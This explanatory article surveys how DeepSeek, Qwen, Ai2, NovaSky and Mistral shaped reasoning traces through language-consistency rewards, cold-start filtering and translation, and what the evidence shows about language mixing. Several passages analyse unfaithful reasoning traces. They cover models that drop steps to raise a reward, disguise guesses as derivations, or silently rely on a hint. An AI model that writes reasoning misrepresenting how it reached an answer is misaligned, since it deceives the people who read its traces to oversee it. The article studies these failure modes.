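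The division by the standard deviation also affects the accuracy reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a "difficulty bias", in which very easy and very hard questions produce almost uniform rewards and dividing by their small standard deviation can make training unstable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the effect for an accuracy reward by itself. If *p* is now the model's chance of answering a question correctly, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the average of *p*. An improvement in *p* then carries a weight of:

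$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

That is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 4.6 for one it gets right 95% of the time.

Magnifying small differences in reward does little harm if the differences are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum noise in the training update grows as the variance of the rewards within a group shrinks. Checking a numerical answer against a reference leaves little room for noise, but counting words by language leaves more. A word counter that mistook a variable name for a foreign word could push a trace written entirely in English from +1 to −1.

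A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The four correct outputs above would then get +0.05 or −0.05, while right and wrong answers in an evenly split group would get about +0.5 and −0.5, so language would matter a tenth as much as accuracy.

Without the division, however, the model might not learn from the smaller reward at all. *GDPO* (2026) reports training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time with the usual division and 0% without it, although accuracy was nearly the same (30.2% with it and 29.3% without). The division may therefore be part of the reason that DeepSeek's language reward worked, even though mixing in a few words from another language lowered a trace's reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

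The language reward also rises with some changes that don't make a trace more informative. In the example about the price of pens, two of the twenty words in the source model's trace were Chinese, so it scored 0.9. Translating the two words raises the score to 1.0, but so does deleting them. Adding twenty English words of padding raises it to 0.95. The two Chinese words were only connectives, so deleting them would lose very little. If they had contained a step in the calculation, deleting them would still have raised the language reward to 1.0. The accuracy reward would fall only if the omission led to more wrong answers.

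### DeepSeek's test of the language reward

DeepSeek ran an ablation to find out what the language reward contributed. It applied RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of its small models, once with the reward and once without it, in runs of about 5,000 steps.

Language consistency gradually declined without the language consistency reward but stayed stable throughout the run with it. The published scale goes no lower than 0.86, so even the unrewarded model seems to have kept most of its words in the target language. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on AIME and slightly lower on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable output.

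In January, DeepSeek mentioned only a slight loss of performance. It later said the loss was confined to programming but did not explain it. One possible cause is that code contains a lot of English, in its keywords and often in its variable names. If DeepSeek's word count includes code, a model reasoning in Chinese would lose reward for drafting a program in its trace, and might learn to draft less. But DeepSeek plots only one run for each condition, so a slight difference could also be chance.

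The experiment is better evidence about whether the language reward works than about how much accuracy DeepSeek-R1 lost because of it. The test model has about 7 billion parameters, roughly one hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's total. Its starting point is also unclear. DeepSeek describes it as using "the same cold start data as DeepSeek-R1", but elsewhere in the same document says the distilled models were trained on the 800,000 examples from the second round of SFT. If the test model learned from those examples, most of its training traces came from a checkpoint that had already had RL with the language reward, and DeepSeek had removed the mixed-language traces. That training might make it easier for the model to stay in one language, so the reward might reduce its accuracy less than it reduced DeepSeek-R1's.

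Under either description, the model started from curated traces but, like DeepSeek-R1, still drifted towards mixing languages once RL rewarded only its answers. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) still found mixing in the released DeepSeek-R1, so the language-consistency reward did not eliminate the problem.

DeepSeek used only Chinese and English questions for RL. The accuracy loss can be larger in other languages. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that a similar reward reduced accuracy most in languages with little training data. In the multilingual training runs of *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), rewarding English reasoning gave accuracy 6.6 percentage points higher than rewarding reasoning in the question's language.

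DeepSeek's ablation also does not measure faithfulness. One would expect comparable accuracy on AIME whether the rewarded model did the same reasoning and wrote it down in one language, or left some steps out of the trace and worked them out internally. A loss of accuracy would not show that the traces had become less faithful either, since a model could depend fully on its written reasoning and reason less well in the required language. Hint and perturbation tests on both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model could help distinguish these cases, but DeepSeek reports only language consistency and the two accuracy scores.

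## How Qwen3, OLMo 3, Sky-T1 and Magistral handled readability

Other developers of open reasoning models faced the same readability problem as DeepSeek and handled it differently. Alibaba's Qwen team published its criteria for discarding reasoning traces for Qwen3. The Allen Institute for AI released the scripts that filtered the data for OLMo 3. NovaSky, a team at UC Berkeley, used one model to reformat another's traces for Sky-T1. The French company Mistral trained its larger Magistral model without traces from other models and rewarded it for staying in one language.

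The four projects' rules check whether the answer is right, whether the text has an acceptable form, and whether the reasoning supports the answer. The first two checks are common and easy to automate. The third is rarer, and it is the only one that comes close to testing faithfulness.

### Where the traces came from

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team used an earlier Qwen model, QwQ-32B, to generate several responses to each problem in mathematics, programming, logic and science. They filtered the responses and trained Qwen3 on a selected subset of those that remained. They aimed to use few examples and training steps, so that the cold start would teach basic reasoning patterns without limiting what RL could do later. The report does not give the number of examples. In the RL stage that followed, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170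 steps.

DeepSeek went back to the base model for its second round of SFT, but the Qwen team kept training the same model, so the cold-start traces directly shaped the largest Qwen3 models. The team trained most of the smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which passed on the style of the traces indirectly.

The SFT data for OLMo 3 is a cold start only in the sense that it comes before RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 45 billion tokens for the SFT of each thinking model, followed by a round of preference training before RL. Ai2 drew partly on existing collections of traces, and from one of them it kept only the reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. OLMo 3 could therefore have inherited any style that those companies' own cleanup had instilled in their models.

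NovaSky released Sky-T1 in January 2025, the month DeepSeek-R1 appeared. NovaSky reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview in 19 hours for less than $450. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview. NovaSky describes no RL stage, so the traces were not strictly cold-start data, but they are an early example of developers rewriting traces before training on them.

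*Magistral* (2025) covers two models. Mistral trained Magistral Medium with RL alone, starting from a chat model, and its AIME score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral cold-started the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small on traces from Magistral Medium, then trained it with RL.

DeepSeek later built a cold start mainly by prompting. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the company had reasoning data without tool use and tool-use data without reasoning, so it wrote system prompts telling the model to call tools while reasoning. DeepSeek says the resulting reasoning "may lack robustness", but the model occasionally produced the desired pattern, which RL could then reinforce. The description of this step includes no readability rules.

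The table sorts the published rules for the four models that learned from traces.

| Model | Answer | Form of the text | Match between thought and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Final answer must be correct | No substantial repetition, inappropriate language mixing or shifts of style | No obvious guesswork; thinking and summary must agree |
| OLMo 3 | Accuracy checks that vary by subject | No truncated or empty outputs, extreme repetition, or 5% or more Chinese characters | None listed |
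| Sky-T1 | Final answer must be correct | Another model rewrites the trace into a standard format | None listed |
| Magistral Small | Final answer must be correct | No short traces from early in RL | None listed |

A few rules don't fit this scheme. The Qwen team discarded responses that looked too similar to its validation questions, and the Allen Institute removed data with unsuitable licences. The institute also removed mentions of training cut-off dates and of the model that produced the text, because a model trained on another model's outputs can otherwise misidentify itself.

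### Checking the answer

Rules for checking answers reveal little about readability, but they determine which traces the other rules are applied to. NovaSky compared math answers with the reference solutions and ran code against tests. The Qwen team also used reference answers and tests, and had people assess the responses when QwQ-32B repeatedly failed a problem. The Allen Institute checked instruction following as well as math and code, and for ordinary conversations it used existing labels to remove unsafe material.

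Keeping only correct traces skews a dataset towards questions that the source model usually answers correctly, as the calculation for DeepSeek's filter showed. To correct for this, Mistral limited how many correct traces it took for each problem from Magistral Medium's RL run and gave extra weight to problems with low success rates. It also had Magistral Medium answer a large and varied set of further questions, because Mistral found that a cold start benefits from variety, whereas RL works well with a small set of clean, difficult problems.

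NovaSky's results suggest that the mix of problems can matter a good deal. Its model scored 43.3% on AIME after training on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems. The score fell to 36.7% when NovaSky added programming problems, and recovered only after the team added harder problems in both subjects. The drop is two questions on a thirty-question test, so it may partly be chance. Still, a readability filter that happens to remove more programming traces than mathematical ones could change a model's scores by changing the mix of problems, even if the style of the traces has no effect.

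### Checking the form

The OLMo 3 filters are the easiest to examine because the Allen Institute provides the thresholds and scripts. The language filter removes any response in which at least 5% of the characters are Chinese. The invented trace about the price of pens, which loses a tenth of DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, would pass. Its Chinese words are short and make up only 4 of the trace's 113 characters, or about 3.5%.

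Under the 5% limit, a response of 20,000 characters could include a 900-character passage in Chinese and stay in the data, although a reader who knows no Chinese would lose a substantial part of the argument. The filter also doesn't check for other languages, so a trace could switch into Russian and still pass. A rough filter may be good enough for the institute's stated aim of encouraging the model to stay in English.

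Its repetition filter is also lenient. It flags only sentences or paragraphs that occur at least ten times and phrases that occur at least fifty times, so a tedious trace that makes the same check nine times still passes. The institute added the filter because open reasoning models sometimes get stuck in loops, even in traces that reach the right answer. It found mass repetition in about 0.1% of QwQ's responses.

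Each filtering stage removed 0 to 1% of most collections. Even if all six stages had each removed 1%, about 94% of the data would have remained. The filters mainly caught breakdowns, so if OLMo 3's traces are readable, that is probably mostly due to the source models and the people who assembled the earlier collections.

The Qwen team's rules on form sound stricter, but outsiders can't apply them because the team didn't give thresholds or say who or what judged the responses. The team discarded responses with "substantial repetition" and with "inappropriate language mixing or stylistic shifts". The word "inappropriate" presumably allows for traces that need two languages, such as translation exercises. The rule against stylistic shifts could also remove an English trace that changes from full sentences to terse notes partway through.

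Later research combines the same two basic tests. In *R3S* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer English questions directly in another language and kept the responses that were both correct and consistently in that language. They used these responses as a cold start to teach the target languages to a small distilled DeepSeek model that wrote poorly in them. They skipped the cold start for two small Qwen3 models, which didn't need it.

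For Sky-T1, NovaSky had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite QwQ's traces into a well-formatted version, partly to make them easier for a program to parse. On APPS, a set of programming problems, NovaSky's checking program took the last block of code as the solution. QwQ often put its solution earlier, so only about 25% of its solutions passed. After the reformatting, more than 90% did.

QwQ's programming ability can't have changed between the two measurements. Without the rewriting, a check for correct answers would have rejected roughly three-quarters of the traces, mostly because of their layout. A correctness filter can therefore reject traces for their format when the checking program cannot find the answer.

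Part of the improvement could have come from GPT-4o-mini correcting some of the code while moving it. If it did, some examples would pair QwQ's reasoning with a corrected solution that QwQ never wrote. NovaSky does not report checking that the code stayed the same. Others could try to settle this by running the code from the middle of the original traces, since QwQ-32B-Preview's weights are public and NovaSky released its data and code.

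### Rewarding one language instead

Mistral trained Magistral Medium without a cold-start dataset, so it had no such data to filter for readability. In early experiments without a language constraint, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral found these outputs coherent but undesirable for users. DeepSeek gave the same justification for its language reward.

Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. It then removed formulas and code from each problem, reasoning trace and answer, and used a fastText classifier to identify the language of each. If all three were classified as the same language, the output received an extra reward of 0.1. Correct format was worth 0.1 and a correct answer another 0.9.

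Mistral's language reward is all or nothing, while DeepSeek's rises with every word in the target language. A classifier picks the language that fits a text best, so a few Chinese connectives in a long English trace probably wouldn't lower Mistral's reward. Mistral also leaves out code, so English keywords in a program can't lower the reward for a trace in another language.

The two companies also scale their rewards differently. If four outputs are all correct and two of them earn Mistral's language bonus, their rewards lie 0.05 above and below the mean. DeepSeek's formula would turn that gap into advantages of +1 and −1. Mistral subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of a much larger batch of outputs. If half the answers to a typical question in that batch are wrong, this standard deviation is about 0.45, and the calculation becomes:

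$$\frac{\pm 0.05}{0.45} \approx \pm 0.11$$

Language then has about a ninth of the influence it would under DeepSeek's formula, and it cannot dominate on questions the model already answers reliably. Mistral compared its method with the group formula and with no scaling, and found no significant difference in test scores or output length. It does not report whether the choice affected language mixing.

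Mistral reports that, with these measures, the model follows the user's language with minimal switching, even in languages for which it had no translated problems. On translated versions of AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored 4.3 to 9.9 percentage points lower than in English. Mistral suggests the language constraint may be responsible but notes that the original chat model showed a similar gap.

In its system prompt, Mistral calls the reasoning trace an "inner monologue" and tells the model to be as casual and as long as it wants, then asks for a short, self-contained summary with every critical step. According to Mistral, inviting the model to be casual made its outputs more varied, which improved exploration during RL. Mistral mostly relied on the summary for readability, whereas DeepSeek had annotators restyle the reasoning itself for users.

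The cold start on Magistral Medium's traces helped Magistral Small. The table gives Magistral Small's percentage scores with each kind of training alone and with both.

| Test | SFT on traces only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

Mistral chose the SFT checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which may inflate the scores of the models with SFT on that test, but the benefit of SFT is larger on AIME 2025. The experiment supports using a cold start but doesn't test whether cleaning the data helps, because Magistral Medium had already learned to stay in one language before it wrote the traces. Mistral also observed that the cold-started model gave far less varied responses, and adjusted the RL settings to encourage exploration. The Qwen team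 kept its own cold start small, hoping to limit this kind of drawback.

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a language-consistency reward and top-p sampling, which limits the model's choice of each token to the most probable candidates. DeepSeek recorded which candidates were available when the model wrote each output and applied the same restriction when calculating the training update. It reports that this "effectively preserves language consistency during RL", but gives no figures. A plausible reason is that a switch of language often begins with an improbable token, which RL can't reinforce if the model never samples it.

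### Checking the thought against the answer

The Qwen team's rule against inconsistency covers mismatches between a response's thinking and its summary. Suppose a model finds the price of twelve pens by counting packs in its thinking, but in its summary divides two dollars by three and multiplies by twelve. Both methods give eight dollars, so the response would pass an answer check, but the Qwen rule would presumably discard it. DeepSeek tried to prevent such mismatches by telling DeepSeek-V3 to keep its summaries faithful to the traces, while the Qwen team looked for them in finished responses.

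This rule protects users who read only the summary. It compares two texts with each other, not with the model's computation, so it does not test whether either is faithful. For example, a model that took its answer from a professor's hint could leave the hint out of both texts.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) uses a rule that separates the match from the form more cleanly. A judging model receives the question, the correct answer and the reasoning, and decides whether the reasoning is consistent overall and sufficient to justify the answer. The judge is instructed to accept mistakes that the trace later corrects, and to ignore grammar, style and length unless they affect the logic. The terse Chinese shorthand for the pens problem would have a fair chance of passing under this rule, though a language filter would reject it. But passing shows only that the reasoning is sufficient,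 which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Another version of the rule excludes reasoning that starts from the answer. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to reject DeepSeek-R1 traces that were incomplete or trivial, or that used a final, given or suggested answer in their own justification. This is sensible because a derivation that assumes its conclusion is bad training material. But if a question contained a suggested answer, the filter could reject a trace that admitted relying on it, which hint tests would count as more faithful, and keep one that relied on it silently. The effect was probably slight, because the filter removed only a few examples.

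The chemistry researchers then had a model shorten the traces. They instructed it to keep the original sequence of thoughts and all the information needed to reach the answer, and specifically to preserve checks and backtracking. A model that followed these instructions could not hide a failed attempt, but the prompt alone does not show that the model followed them. DeepSeek may not have used similar instructions.

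The Qwen team filtered the questions, but not the traces, by whether reasoning mattered. They had an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, attempt every question without writing any reasoning, and removed the ones it got right to keep the new model from relying on "superficial guessing". If a model can answer a question without a trace, the trace may be unnecessary, so removing such questions makes it more likely that the remaining traces contribute to the answers.

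The rule therefore roughly resembles the perturbation tests. Its weakness is that the test uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but QwQ-32B wrote the traces. QwQ-32B might immediately answer a question that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could not, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct might have answered some questions correctly by luck.

### What removing admitted guesses selects for

The Qwen team also discarded responses that "clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning". This rule seems to test whether the reasoning supports the answer, but its effect depends on how "clearly" was interpreted, because guesses are easiest to detect when they are described as guesses in the trace.

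An example with invented numbers shows what could follow. Take 100 traces with correct answers. In 70 of them the source model derives the answer. In 20 it guesses and admits it, with a remark such as "I can't work this out, so I'll try 12." In the other 10 it guesses but presents the guess as the result of a derivation. A filter that removes every admitted guess and misses every disguised one has this effect:

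| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Derived answers | 70 (70%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Admitted guesses | 20 (20%) | 0 |
| Disguised guesses | 10 (10%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Filtering raises the share of disguised guesses in the dataset from 10% to 12.5%. A reader could spot two-thirds of the guesses before filtering but none of those that remain, so the dataset looks more rigorous than it is.

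The filter arguably did what it was meant to do. Guesses of both kinds fell from 30% of the data to 12.5%, so real derivations make up a larger share of what the model trains on. If the model learns to work problems out more often and guess less, the increase in disguised guesses may never matter. Keeping the admitted guesses would also have taught the model that guessing is acceptable.

The outcome depends on which habit the model learns, and it may learn different habits for different questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all 30 guesses were on hard questions, where the source model produced only 10 derivations. Of these 40 traces, 10 are disguised guesses. Filtering would remove all 20 open guesses, raising the share of disguised guesses on hard questions from 25% to 50%.

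The later RL would not necessarily correct this. A reward for the final answer is the same for a lucky guess as for a correct derivation, whether or not the trace labels the guess as one. The reward favours derivation where guesses are rarely correct, as with numerical answers, but it gives the model no incentive to indicate when it cannot solve a question.

A filter that catches some disguised guesses would do better. Let *a* be the share of admitted guesses, *h* the share of disguised ones, and *c* the fraction of disguised guesses that the filter catches. If it removes all the admitted guesses and no derivations, the share of disguised guesses in the remaining data is:

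$$\frac{h(1-c)}{1-a-hc}$$

This is no higher than the original share *h* if *c* is at least *a*/(1 − *h*). In the first example, the filter would need to catch about 22% of the disguised guesses to keep their share from rising. If it caught half, the share would fall to 6.7%. A judge that assesses the reasoning step by step might catch that many, but a search for phrases like "I'll guess" would not. The Qwen team does not say which kind of check it used.

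Rules about form can unintentionally have a similar effect. *JT-DA* (2025), which concerns reasoning about tables, discards traces with too many words from a list of low-information vocabulary. The list includes vague modifiers and contrastive conjunctions, which would normally cover words like "roughly" and "but". The researchers wanted to remove padding, but expressing doubt or revising a conclusion also requires such words, so the filter may favour traces that sound more certain.

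*ProSR* (2026) provides a little evidence from real data. It trains models to reason about the positions of objects in images, and compares three collections of traces before and after filtering. The filter kept 51.2%, 41.5% and 38.6% of the traces. The frequency of "reconsider" fell by about a third in the first collection and about four-fifths in the second, but rose slightly in the third. The researchers take the overall pattern as a sign that the filter removed unstable or poorly grounded reasoning.

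They may be right, since a model that keeps reconsidering may be confused. But a visible change of mind can also be an accurate record of the reasoning, and the counts don't distinguish the two. The counts are also tiny, at 0.009 or less before filtering, so even a large relative change involves few traces.

To find out which habit a model learns from such filtering, developers could train two copies on the same questions, one with the admitted guesses and one without. They could then give both copies problems beyond their ability and compare how often each one guesses and how often it admits guessing. The Qwen team's account of its cold start doesn't include this comparison.

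## What happens when a model must reason in one language

DeepSeek had a model translate its cold-start traces into the language of the question. Translation may remove something useful from the training data if a model switches languages because it reasons better that way, but it loses nothing if the foreign words are only noise.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that do something other than curate cold-start data. Some block other languages while a trained model is writing, which leaves the model unchanged. Others reward the model for using one language during RL, which gives it many training steps to adjust. Translating the training traces changes the examples from which the model learns to reason. One of these interventions can lower accuracy even if the others do not.

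### Blocking other languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, the model whose traces NovaSky used for Sky-T1. The model switched languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, although only about 4% of the tokens were English. It switched in 0.6% of its answers to the English versions.

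The researchers then stopped the model from choosing English tokens, except in mathematical expressions. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 correct answers. But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that the model handles such questions best in Chinese but still tends to switch to English.

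Both results may depend more on which language the model is stronger in than on mixing itself. With no restriction, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 92.6% on the English MATH500 problems, where it almost never mixed languages, and 90.6% on the Chinese ones, where it usually did. On the entrance examination, it scored 84.3% in English and 87.7% in Chinese. Access to English therefore helped on MATH500, where the model was better in English, and hurt on the entrance examination, where it was better in Chinese.

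*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports a broader comparison. The researchers gave logic puzzles in six languages to three distilled DeepSeek models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each puzzle has two to eight characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who lies. The researchers restricted the reasoning trace to one script (writing system) at a time but did not restrict the final answer. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in per cent.

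| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script | Latin script | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |

On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did much better in Latin script, which presumably meant mostly English, than when they could choose freely, so their usual mixture was not the best available. Allowing both Latin script and Chinese characters also gave lower averages for these languages than Latin script alone. One exception was the 32-billion-parameter model, which solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could combine Arabic script with Chinese characters, but only 37% in Arabic script alone and 45% in Chinese characters alone.

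Restricting the distilled models to Chinese characters lowered their scores on Chinese puzzles by only one point, compared with 5.6 points for QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese mathematics. The tests differ, but the distilled models also mixed languages less to begin with, so the restriction removed less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, switched languages in 21% of its Chinese MATH500 answers in the tests by Li and colleagues. The distilled models may have learned to reason without English from their filtered training data.

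Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, steered the language of the trace without blocking any words. They began each trace with a statement, written in the requested language, that the model would think in that language. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On much easier school mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

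This experiment mainly measures how much accuracy falls when the model's whole trace moves from English into a language it handles less well. Without the added sentence, the model wrote almost entirely in English when told to think in French. There was hardly any mixing to remove, so the lower accuracy is little evidence of whether mixing helps.

### Why blocking overstates the cost

Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking English words while a model reasons in Chinese may lower accuracy simply because it forces the model to continue from unlikely wording, a restriction it wasn't trained for. For example, the model might give the English word "undefined" a probability of 90% and the first character of a Chinese equivalent 3%. If the English word is blocked, the model has to use the 3% option and continue from there. The researchers could have checked for this effect by blocking a similar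 number of ordinary Chinese words.

Fine-tuning on Chinese traces trains a model on the Chinese term in context, along with the reasoning that follows it. RL then reinforces the wording that leads to correct answers. The 5.6-point loss under blocking therefore does not show that translating the cold-start traces would hurt performance. Even if blocking caused no loss, translation could still do harm, because a translator can introduce mistakes that blocking cannot.

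### Rewarding one language during RL

A language reward lets the model adapt during training. In DeepSeek's small experiment, the reward reduced accuracy only slightly. *R3S* goes beyond DeepSeek's Chinese and English and tests a similar reward in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. For each of three small models, the researchers ran RL from the same checkpoint with and without a reward of 0.1 for using the target language. They also tested their own method, also called R3S.

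The table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems in the five languages, in per cent.

| Training | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without a language reward | 41.9 | 48.1 | 63.0 |
| RL with a language reward | 32.0 | 36.7 | 55.6 |
| The R3S method | 36.2 | 47.4 | 63.7 |

Without a language reward, the models almost never reasoned in the language of the question. With it, both Qwen models did so nearly every time but scored 7 to 11 points lower. The distilled DeepSeek model learned to reason in four of the languages but never learned to reason in Korean. It scored 38.9% on Korean questions, higher than on any other language, probably because it kept reasoning in a language it was better at.

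The R3S method recovered most or all of the loss in the Qwen models. It trains a model to translate English problems it can already solve, then to solve the translations in the new language. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets the opening of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint and tries again. After this training, Qwen3-4B always reasoned in the question's language and was slightly more accurate than the unrestricted version.

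The comparison is not quite even, because R3S includes translation practice that the unrestricted model did not get. The R3S version of Qwen3-4B also scored 68.8% on English questions, 5 points higher than its average in the other languages. Still, the results suggest that much of the accuracy lost by reasoning in one language is due to too little practice in that language, and that training can reduce the loss.

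### What translating the traces can change

A careful translation can preserve the steps of a trace and their order, including failed attempts and checks. It can also keep every number, which a program could check by comparing the two versions. But translation changes almost all of the tokens the model learns to reproduce.

Requiring a model to reason in one language can change how many tokens each step takes. Li and colleagues point out that "undefined" is one token for QwQ-32B-Preview, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so translation can change how much computation it does between steps. One of the Chinese terms can also mean "meaningless", and the other can suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet.

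Terse notation may also disappear. The shorthand "12÷3 → 4包" from the pens example is easy to translate into English, but a translator asked for readable text might turn it into a full sentence. A model trained on the translation would then learn to write the same steps in full sentences.

The source model may also know a fact better in one language. QwQ-32B-Preview often used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" while reasoning in Chinese, and Li and colleagues suspect that it has limited capacity to store such terms in several languages. Putting the Chinese name into the training trace might teach a new model the term, or it might teach the model to use a name that it associates only weakly with the mathematics.

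Translation can also introduce mistakes. In an example from *R3S*, a translation of a problem changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral" and lost a condition needed for the solution. COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, scored this version higher (0.872) than the correct one (0.831). The same mistake in a reasoning trace would train the model on a step that doesn't follow. Checking the final answer would miss the mistake if the translator left the answer unchanged.

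Translation can also make a trace more useful. In an experiment in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted Swahili or Telugu traces into a model's answers to questions in other languages. Accuracy usually rose when they first translated the traces into English. Whether translation helps or harms may therefore depend on whether it moves the trace into or out of a language the model knows well.

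Qi and colleagues provide the most direct test of training on translated traces. They had GPT-4o-mini translate mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1 into Japanese, Thai and Telugu, then fine-tuned a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 of them. They asked the model to think in the language of the training traces, whatever the language of the question. These are the average AIME results, in per cent.

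| Language of the traces | Traces in that language: before, after 100, after 250 | Accuracy: before, after 100, after 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 42, 76, 65 | 14.6, 4.9, 9.0 |
| Thai | 29, 100, 92 | 18.6, 4.6, 8.0 |
| Telugu | 16, 100, 100 | 24.3, 0.2, 0.8 |

Training on a hundred examples changed the language of the traces, but accuracy fell sharply. Much of the loss probably came from the change of language. Before the training, only 16% of the traces were in Telugu, so the model had reached most of its 24.3% accuracy by reasoning in languages it knew better. On Japanese questions, however, accuracy fell from 8.3% to 4.4% even though the model already wrote in Japanese 73% of the time, so the change of language may not explain the whole loss.

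Qi and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy on the same traces in English, so their experiment can't separate the effect of translation from that of the extra training. The experiment also differs from a cold start because the model could already reason and had no RL afterwards. RL might have repaired much of the damage. In *R3S*, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on solutions that a larger model wrote in the target languages gave 29.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% from RL with a language reward.

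### Why models mix languages

Researchers have offered three explanations for language mixing: the base model learned to reason in more than one language, switching helps the model solve problems, and RL strengthens switches that happen to appear in correct answers. All three could be true of the same model.

There is good evidence that language mixing depends partly on the base model. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no later training, mixed languages in 15% of its Chinese MATH500 answers, and its chat version did so in 9%. A base model's dominant languages also help explain which languages appear. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined about 7,000 traces by 15 models and found that most prompts in other languages led to mixed traces dominated by English. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to traces dominated by Chinese, although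 none of these languages is related to Chinese or shares its script.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* also examines the models' intermediate layers using the logit lens, which converts a layer's state into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. When the 70-billion-parameter distilled model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin-script tokens dominated most layers and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. On harder puzzles, the share of Latin script rose both in the layers and in the written trace. This fits the idea that the model falls back on a stronger language, but there were only seven levels of difficulty, and two things that both increase with difficulty will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

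Language mixing can increase without RL. DeepSeek made its distilled models only by fine-tuning on filtered traces, yet they mixed languages more on the logic puzzles than the models they were fine-tuned from. On a scale where 0 means a single language, the average for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.07 to 0.23. Longer traces may account for some of the increase, since they leave more room for switching. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's data was mostly in English and Chinese. If so, training on it could have taught the models to bring those languages into their reasoning about French or Arabic questions, even if the filter had removed every mixed trace.

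RL can still make mixing more common. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints of a model with 1.5 billion parameters during RL with GRPO. The share of its answers that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% over 1,800 steps. Through step 800, mixed answers scored higher on average than answers in one language, so GRPO would have made mixing more probable. At step 1,200, answers in one language scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56, but the share of mixed answers still went on to reach 100%. The published percentages are consistent with only 64 answers per checkpoint, in which case nine answers were in one language at step 1,200.

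These results don't show whether the switches helped. Because GRPO scores whole outputs, it would also strengthen foreign words that happened to appear in correct answers. Comparing finished models doesn't show this either, because developers change several things between training stages. In the tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in 11% of its Chinese answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 27%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the most probable token, whereas DeepSeek sampled.

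To test whether switching languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked or forced single switches and let the model finish each answer. On the entrance examination questions, 2,020 of 2,670 switches did not affect whether the answer was correct, 382 helped and 268 hurt. But changing any word can alter the rest of a long trace. Without a comparison that replaces words with others in the same language, it is hard to tell how many of these effects came from the language.

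The researchers also trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether switching languages would help. Using the probe to block or force switches raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the entrance examination. But on the examination, the probe's score for choosing the right switches was close to zero, so the gain there may have had another cause.

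Some language switches look more like a sign that the model is struggling than a way to solve the problem. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed languages completely after it got stuck, and often still failed. Several studies also find more mixing on harder problems, so a simple comparison of mixed and unmixed answers could make mixing look harmful even if it helped.

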